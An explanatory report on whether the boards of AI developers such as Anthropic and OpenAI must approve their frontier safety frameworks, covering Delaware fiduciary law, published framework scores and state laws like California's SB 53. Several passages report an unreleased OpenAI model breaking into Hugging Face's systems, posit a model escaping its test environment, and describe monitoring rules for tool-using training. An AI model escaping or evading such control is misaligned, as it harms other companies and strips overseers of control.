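# Board adoption of AI safety frameworks and directors' duty of oversight

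## What does it mean for a board to adopt an AI safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks from its highly capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed such policies. Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023, and other developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have since published theirs.

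A board adopts a framework when its directors, or a board committee with delegated power, vote to approve it or a change to it. Without that vote, the framework is a management policy, which executives can issue and rewrite on their own. The difference matters because developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and five of the nine versions date from that year. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware corporate law determines what counts as a vote of their boards and what duties directors owe when they vote.

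### What a framework contains

An AI safety framework usually has four parts. A capability threshold describes an ability that a model might develop and that would make severe harm much more likely. Safeguards are the protections that the developer promises to have in place once a model reaches a threshold. A decision procedure names the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and an amendment clause names the people who can change the framework.

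OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for a model's cybersecurity capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. The Critical threshold covers, among other things, a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At that level OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can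 reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same panel and procedure, and the amendment clause does not provide for a board vote.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Once a model reaches that level, a lot of money and risk depend on how the halt is worded, what counts as having "specified" a safeguard, and who may change either.

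A board that votes only on amendments to a safety framework would not vote on reductions in safeguards that the framework already permits. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

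Frameworks also differ in how much they commit a company to do. For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. A board that approves such a document approves a plan and a recommendation, and its vote does not turn the recommendation into a commitment.

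Approving a framework differs from approving a model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then share it with the board. The board's approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

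### Who does what in a Delaware corporation

Stockholders elect the directors, who form the board, and officers such as the chief executive run the company from day to day. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" make a large company workable because they let directors leave a matter to officers and supervise them instead of deciding it themselves. A safety framework can therefore be valid company policy even if no director voted on it.

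Stockholders have no say in ordinary policies of this sort. Their main power is over the board's membership. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors, with or without cause, though there are exceptions for boards with staggered terms and for directors elected by holders of a particular class of stock.

A board adopts an AI safety framework by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. On a board of nine, the default quorum is five, and three of those five can adopt the framework. The company's charter or bylaws can require a larger vote. They can also lower the quorum to a third, so that two of the nine directors would be enough. If a director reads a draft and tells the chief executive that it looks fine, the board has not adopted it. The board can adopt a framework without meeting or discussing it if every director consents in writing or by electronic message. If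 any director declines, the board must meet to adopt it.

A board can also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. For companies formed since July 1996, the main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that the statute requires stockholders to approve. A safety framework is neither, so even a committee with a single member could lawfully adopt one.

Directors are not expected to be experts in virology or computer security. The statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the source's competence, and the company must have chosen any outside experts with reasonable care. This rule is sensible, but it means that directors who vote on a threshold for biological weapons will often depend on the people who drafted it.

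### Four degrees of board involvement

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to stop training any model that can break into well-defended systems unaided until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. The executives now want to let training continue for up to ninety days while the testers work. The framework's amendment clause determines who has to agree to this change, and so whether the board has a role in the decision.

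| What the framework provides | Who must act before the change takes effect | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| The board must approve changes | A majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum, or all nine in writing | A resolution in the board's minutes, or nine written consents filed with them |
| A board committee must approve changes | A majority of the members at a committee meeting with a quorum, or all of them in writing | The same kinds of record, in the committee's files |
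| The board is informed of changes or "oversees" them | The chief executive or another officer | The officer's decision, and minutes or papers showing what the directors heard |
| Nothing: the document is silent on the board | The chief executive or another officer | Whatever management chooses to keep |

The gap between the second row and the third is the widest because it changes what happens if the directors do nothing. If the board or a committee must approve the amendment, inaction blocks it and training stays stopped, whereas if the board is only informed, the amendment takes effect anyway. The directors can intervene in all four cases, because the officers work under their direction. But to overrule their own chief executive on a change already in effect, they have to notice it, put it on an agenda and find a majority.

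There is a fair argument for committee approval. Three directors who meet every month on safety may well understand the ninety-day clause better than nine who see it once, in a meeting that also covers the budget and an acquisition. A committee also means fewer people to persuade.

The word "oversees" needs the most careful reading because it can leave unclear whether a board has the power to reject a change. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) used the word again in November 2026 for the same committee's role in the company's judgments about its models. Neither OpenAI text makes clear whether the committee can reject a change before it takes effect.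 Anthropic's board, by contrast, approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of that board. OpenAI's framework also refers only to "material" updates, and in most companies management will decide which updates are material.

A board may vote on a framework that doesn't mention board approval, because the chief executive asked for a vote or because a standing resolution requires one. The absence of such a clause shows only that the developer has not publicly promised board approval.

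Minutes are the formal account of what a board did. A law-firm guide on the legal commentary site Mondaq advises boards to record every resolution and approval, the substance of management's risk reports, and the fact that directors asked questions. Section 220 of the corporation statute gives stockholders a right to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. The law blog Delaware Litigation noted that the amended section includes board minutes and board actions among those records. Stockholders would have a harder time obtaining a memo that circulated only among executives.

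The public sees much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to publishing a log of changes, which can show that the ninety-day clause was added and give management's reasons. Anthropic's log covers all nine versions of its policy but doesn't record how any director voted or what the board read beforehand. Evidence of a vote is therefore available mainly to people who already have some legal claim on the company.

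### What directors owe when they vote

Suppose that during the extra ninety days under the amendment, the model escapes its test environment and damages another company's systems. Anyone who wants to hold the directors responsible has to start with their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who manage property for others. The law firm Mintz (2022) explained that directors and officers owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and that stockholders cannot sue the corporation itself for a breach. Directors do not owe these duties to the company whose systems were damaged, though it may have other claims.

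The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, directors must consider the information material to the decision and read management's papers critically. Courts find a breach only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would have done.

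The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit, not their own, and forbids them to break the law for profit. It includes the duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty after the Delaware case that first recognised it. This duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and to act on the warnings they receive.

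The business judgment rule protects most board decisions. A court will not second-guess a decision, however unwise it later looks, if a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. The rule would probably protect a deliberate vote for the ninety-day amendment after a proper briefing.

Section 102(b)(7) of the statute also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware extended this option, known as exculpation, to certain officers in August 2022, but not for suits brought on the corporation's behalf, as Cal Corporate Law noted in *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?* A chief executive who carelessly loosens a framework can therefore still be personally liable in such suits, even if the charter protects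 directors who are equally careless.

When directors harm their own company, the legal claim belongs to the company, but the directors control the company and are unlikely to bring the claim. Under strict conditions, a stockholder may bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines as for-profit companies meant to produce a public benefit. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in the charter. This requirement does not by itself create a duty to the people who are meant to benefit, although it sounds close to a legal duty to take AI safety seriously.

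At the invented company, the executives write a memo in favour of the ninety-day amendment, all nine directors consent by e-mail that afternoon, and the secretary files the consents with the minutes. The executives needed every director's consent, which changing a management policy would not have required, and any one director could have stopped the e-mail vote and forced a discussion. But the directors relied on the people who wanted the change, the law protects them from most claims of carelessness, and no outsider learns how the decision was made. This leaves open whether the vote makes anyone more answerable for the change or only adds signatures to a decision the executives had already made.

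## Which developers' boards approve their safety frameworks?

Anthropic's board must approve every change to its safety framework. OpenAI has two frameworks, and neither requires a board vote before a change takes effect. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks, but there is much more public evidence about the role of their executives than about the role of their directors.

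| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | What the directors do | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Vote on every change; receive quarterly updates on reported noncompliance | The new version by its effective date, with a log of changes |
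| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not specified | The chief executive or a designee, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision | A log of the main changes, inside the framework |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The Safety Advisory Group, any of five named officers, or executive leadership | Not specified; the legal department runs the process | The Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland receive material updates "for oversight" | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days |

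### Anthropic

Anthropic's amendment clause has no exception for small changes. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, made five listed changes and corrected typos and formatting. On a plain reading of the clause, all of these needed the board's approval. Requiring approval for every change is a little clumsy, but it avoids arguments about which changes are important enough for the directors to see.

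Under the clause, the board approves changes but doesn't propose them. Directors who wanted a stricter threshold would have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose one, or use their general power under Delaware law to instruct the officers.

The directors also have to vote often. Anthropic issued four amended versions in the nineteen weeks after it rewrote the policy in February 2026. If Anthropic followed the policy's clause on board approval, the board approved a new version about every five weeks. The policy is 21 pages long and covers questions such as how to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Directors who see it that often may come to know it very well, or they may start to approve changes with little scrutiny, and the published log would not show which.

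The Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power over changes to the policy than over risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The board must consult the Trust about a change to the policy, but the clause does not oblige the board to follow the Trust's advice. When a risk report needs the board's approval because it relies on the risks that other developers already create, the Trust must approve it too. The Trust can also require an outside review of any risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer but only has to consult the board.

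But these powers come from the policy, and the board can amend the policy after only consulting the Trust. Under the policy's text, the board could therefore remove the Trust's right to approve risk reports even if the Trust objected. The Trust's better protection is its power to elect a majority of the directors.

Much of what Anthropic plans to do falls outside the amendment clause. The company sets out its concrete goals for security, alignment and other safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require either to approve it. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to meet it.

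Suppose the Roadmap gave a date by which the company would keep complete logs of its important AI development work, and executives then postponed that date by a year. The Responsible Scaling Policy would not change, so the board would have no amendment to vote on. The directors would see the new Roadmap and could object, but the delay could take effect without their approval.

Existing safeguards can change in a similar way. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits either to keep the safeguard as described or to track and report notable departures, generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. The board ordinarily sees a risk report only after executives have approved it, so directors could learn that a safeguard has weakened some months after the fact.

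The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes what Anthropic calls "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Every policy needs someone to interpret it, but an officer who decides what a threshold means can sometimes change the policy's effect without requesting an amendment. For example, if the officer reads "significantly help" narrowly in the biological weapons threshold, fewer models will reach that threshold, even though the text the board approved stays the same.

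Between votes, directors depend on the information they receive. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company updates the board on these reports every quarter. It includes reports it could not substantiate, which is sensible because the people who judge a complaint unfounded may be close to the people it concerns. The company must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

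Under the policy, any report about the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. The policy does not require this for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk reports with that officer. Staff can send a report about the chief executive to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, but that executive presumably still works for the chief executive.

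About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the board approved each amendment. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a heavily revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The chief executive or a designee makes decisions about both amendments and models after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

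The group has little power to restrain the chief executive, though it can inform him. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs to make. The framework states that leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI's directors are therefore the main internal check. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and, in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, described it as overseeing major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from executives, but the board has the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. On this wording, the committee would have to take any objection to an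 amendment to the full board. Conditions that state attorneys general have attached to the committee may give it more power than the framework does.

The framework is also slightly unclear about which board it refers to. The 2025 text places the committee under "the OpenAI Board of Directors", whereas OpenAI's 2026 documents place it under the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's board most likely holds the power to reverse decisions, and a new version of the framework could state this in one sentence.

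OpenAI's directors are less certain than Anthropic's to hear about suspected breaches. Any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI commits to tracking reports and investigating them appropriately. The framework doesn't require a regular report to the board. The committee can ask for one, and other internal rules may well require it, but under the framework alone the directors need to know there is a reason to ask.

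When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it said its Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents therefore have to work together, but their amendment rules differ.

The newer framework has a section headed "Update and approval process" that names no approver. Proposals for updates may come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. For more detail on how the company governs deployments, the newer framework refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives final decisions to the chief executive. This suggests that the chief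 executive also makes the final decision on updates, although the text does not state this.

Material updates to OpenAI's framework go to both the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. The Irish directors also oversee systemic risk under the framework for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't require their agreement to material updates.

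The hypothetical ninety-day extension, which would let training continue while outside testers check the safeguards, would go through a different approval process at each company. If the rule on stopping training were in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose the change, consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and get the board's approval. Anthropic would publish the new text no later than the day it took effect.

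If the rule were in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could approve the extension after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The directors could step in, but training could continue until they did. If the rule were in the Frontier Governance Framework, the same change would go before the directors if it counted as material. OpenAI would then have thirty days after the update to publish its reasons, by which time a third of the ninety days could have passed.

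### The unfinished rewrite at OpenAI

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It did so because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no date for the new version and didn't say who would approve it.

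In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and listed twelve key changes, including new criteria for choosing which dangers to track and new reports on capabilities and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) understate that revision by dating most of the existing document to 2023.

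OpenAI does not appear to have released a rewritten Preparedness Framework yet. On 1 September, it placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for its new practice of writing structured safety arguments before continuing major training runs. That framework could become part of the rewrite or a separate document.

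In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, though it didn't promise to. Astra seems to have reached it before the update, so OpenAI had to handle its first Critical model under a text it had expected to replace. The company did slow down, pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold.

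OpenAI's working rules changed considerably. The company had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the company had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not monitoring it.

By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.) For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem within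 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

These stricter rules look good, but OpenAI had not yet amended its framework when it announced them in a blog post. Unless it writes them into the framework, it could relax them as easily as it announced them. Even a clause requiring the board to approve every amendment would not cover them, because board approval protects only the rules written in the framework.

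In November, OpenAI described further rules that require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. OpenAI wrote that its judgments at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is weaker than the April 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope. The difference may just be loose drafting in a blog post, but if OpenAI intends it, the change belongs in the framework, with a named approver.

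### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

At the other large developers, AI is one business among several. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses that long predate their frontier models. Directors at these companies would have to divide their time between a safety framework and other businesses, such as advertising, office software, online retail or rockets.

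*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written commitments of these five companies and seven others. These are the twelve developers that published frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

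The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Frameworks score lower for saying that a company "may consider" a step than for saying that it will take it. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

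The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for an overall score of 34%. Board-level oversight is one of six parts of the governance group, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. If those six parts counted equally, which they may not, board oversight would make up about 4% of the overall score. A company could therefore add or drop a requirement for board approval with little effect on its ranking.

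The table gives the overall and governance scores and two of the governance criteria. "Release decisions" measures how clearly the framework sets out who decides whether to develop or deploy a model, and on what basis. "Risk officer" measures whether the framework provides for an executive specifically responsible for risk.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Release decisions | Risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
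| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% or more | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% or more | 0% |
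| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 25% |

Governance is the area where the companies could most easily improve by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. The gap was smaller in the other three areas. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow ideas about governance from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. Because a rule about who approves an amendment requires no new science, it is among the easiest provisions to borrow.

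A company can score highly for release decisions without its directors making them. OpenAI scored 75%, and its procedure ends with the chief executive. Microsoft also scored 75%, and it scored highest on naming the people who own each risk because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, although Stelling and colleagues found that the framework doesn't clearly define the officer's responsibilities. These arrangements make it easier to identify the responsible executive at Microsoft, but they don't establish whether the board approved the framework.

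Meta presents a similar problem. Its framework refers to a specific leadership team, which earned it partial credit for having a management risk committee, and its release procedure is clear. Meta also commits to updating the framework based on what it observes in models after release. This shows that the company expects to change the document, but not whether directors will vote on the changes.

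Amazon's framework received the highest score of the twelve for protecting models against theft, but its governance score was 21%. Its description of security measures runs to nearly three pages and includes particular encryption standards. Such detailed engineering commitments are useful, but they don't show an outsider who could relax them.

Google DeepMind scored only 12% for governance, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it relies heavily on discretionary wording. In one passage they quote, the company's mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The passage doesn't specify who would decide this. It could be an engineer, a committee of executives or Alphabet's directors.

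xAI's rules on release were among the vaguest. The company reserves the possibility that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", and Stelling and colleagues observed that each step in its response to an incident depends on discretion. With wording this loose, a board vote would add little, because executives could do almost anything without changing the text.

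G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four managers, who are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Despite its name, approval by this body is not, on its own, approval by the board of directors. The body earned G42 a score of 90% for having a management risk committee. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a connection that the researchers disclose and that is relevant to G42's second place for governance.

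Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, not the policy as rewritten in 2026. They also left out the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic's current amendment clause covers only changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it doesn't show whether the board must approve changes to the compliance framework.

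The researchers scored what companies had written and could not observe what they did. A company's internal practices may be stronger than the ones it describes publicly. Meta's directors may have debated every line of its framework, and a low governance score would not be evidence against that. Companies also have a reason to publish less detail, because detailed commitments can expose them to liability, as Stelling and colleagues accept.

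Developers can also fail to do what their frameworks say. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A developer could likewise fail to follow a clause requiring board approval, and outsiders might take longer to notice than they would with a missing model card, because they can't see whether the board voted.

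For Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, then, "unknown" is a fairer description of the directors' role than "none".

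## Does any law require the board to adopt the framework?

California requires large AI developers to have a safety framework and to follow it, but it doesn't require their boards to approve it. New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law, and lawyers' summaries of the two newer laws don't mention a board vote. In Europe, under a voluntary code, companies should make someone responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. An accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for a board committee, but it isn't law.

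These laws still matter to directors because they can turn a company's promise of a board vote into a legal obligation. Anthropic has made such a promise, but only in a policy it treats as voluntary. It complies with California's law through a different document.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework requirement covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, the enacted text as reproduced in the policy database AGORA). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or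 serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Most are technical, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models, but a few concern who makes decisions. The company has to explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it updates the framework, and what "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure staff follow the framework. SB 53 doesn't define those practices. Approval by the board would presumably qualify, but approval by a committee of managers or a single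 officer might too.

SB 53 places the duty on the company but doesn't specify who within it must make the decision. Delaware's ordinary rule therefore still applies, and executives can adopt the framework unless the decision is reserved for the board.

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, so a developer that chooses to give its board a role in the framework is legally bound to honor it. If the framework requires the directors to approve every amendment, an executive who amends it without a vote puts the company in breach of the law. A developer that leaves the clause out doesn't run that risk, so SB 53 gives a cautious general counsel a small reason to keep the board out of the document.

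SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", require notice before the change takes effect, or set a standard for the justification.

If the rule on stopping training is in the company's framework under SB 53, executives who ignore the rule put the company in breach. If they first amend the rule to allow ninety more days of training, as in the invented example, the company can lawfully continue training, provided that it publishes the new text and its reasons on time. The reasons can be weak, but they can't be materially false or misleading, because SB 53 separately forbids such statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

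Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes subject to the framework duty, and a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. The company pays the penalty, and SB 53 sets none for directors. A breach could still matter to directors because, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues, SB 53 ties the board's duty of oversight to compliance with a statute.

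The attorney general would first have to find out about the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the criticism is fair. It applies especially to a missing board vote, because board minutes are private, while anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework.

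### What SB 53 sends to directors

SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety and transparency rules, which could include a failure to follow the company's framework. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

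If a report accuses an officer or director, SB 53 lets the company withhold it from that person but not from the other officers and directors. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on complaints about the chief executive, because a qualifying complaint must reach the other directors by the next quarterly update. The law also gives OpenAI's directors regular reports, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee.

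SB 53 requires the reporting channel only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. The channel also doesn't cover a breach of a voluntary policy unless the breach violates the statute or creates a sufficiently serious danger.

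It is also unclear which directors should get these reports at OpenAI. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, and a limited liability company doesn't need a board of directors. It would make sense to send the reports to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework doesn't provide for this.

In some respects, SB 53 requires large developers to disclose more to state officials than to their own directors. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. They must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or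 serious injury. SB 53 doesn't require them to tell the board at the same time. Most chief executives would surely call their directors before calling the state, but as a matter of good management or Delaware law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version uses California's language for the framework, including the requirement to describe internal governance practices, and California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Wiley lists no duty to obtain the board's approval.

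New York's penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general enforces them, and the law gives private parties no right to sue. As in California, a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, so the state could enforce a promise of board approval in that framework.

The RAISE Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with it that identifies their main place of business and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Wiley's account of that statement doesn't mention who approves the safety framework. The office could perhaps require developers to disclose this later, because it can write rules that add reporting and publication requirements. It would have a harder time using that power to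 require a board vote, because such a rule would change who makes the decision rather than what the developer reports.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

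LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill that the legislature passed, lists internal governance among the subjects a framework must address, without mentioning a board vote. It also refers to requirements for publishing audit results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the law and that private parties can't sue under it.

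These audits could make a promised board vote much easier to check. If a framework requires the directors to approve amendments, an auditor testing compliance should ask for the minutes or written consents. The public might then learn that a vote took place without seeing the minutes, depending on what auditors examine and how much detail they publish. But auditors can check only the commitments a framework contains, so a developer whose framework leaves approval to the chief executive could pass its audit even if no director had read the framework.

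Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. If so, it is easiest for a developer to write one framework that satisfies all three. That framework would have to describe the company's internal governance, but it would not have to give the board a vote.

### The European Code and the White House accord

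The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the Code's first commitment, quoted in a template for safety frameworks (METR, 2025), signatories commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". The signatory is the company, so "adopting" doesn't by itself require a vote by the directors.

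The Code is more specific about oversight. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define, assign and document responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. These responsibilities cover overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work of managing it, and providing assurance that this work is adequate. Oversight is the natural role for directors, but a board can oversee a framework that it never approved. OpenAI's rules for its Irish subsidiary allow this. The summary contains no requirement for a particular person or body to confirm the framework.

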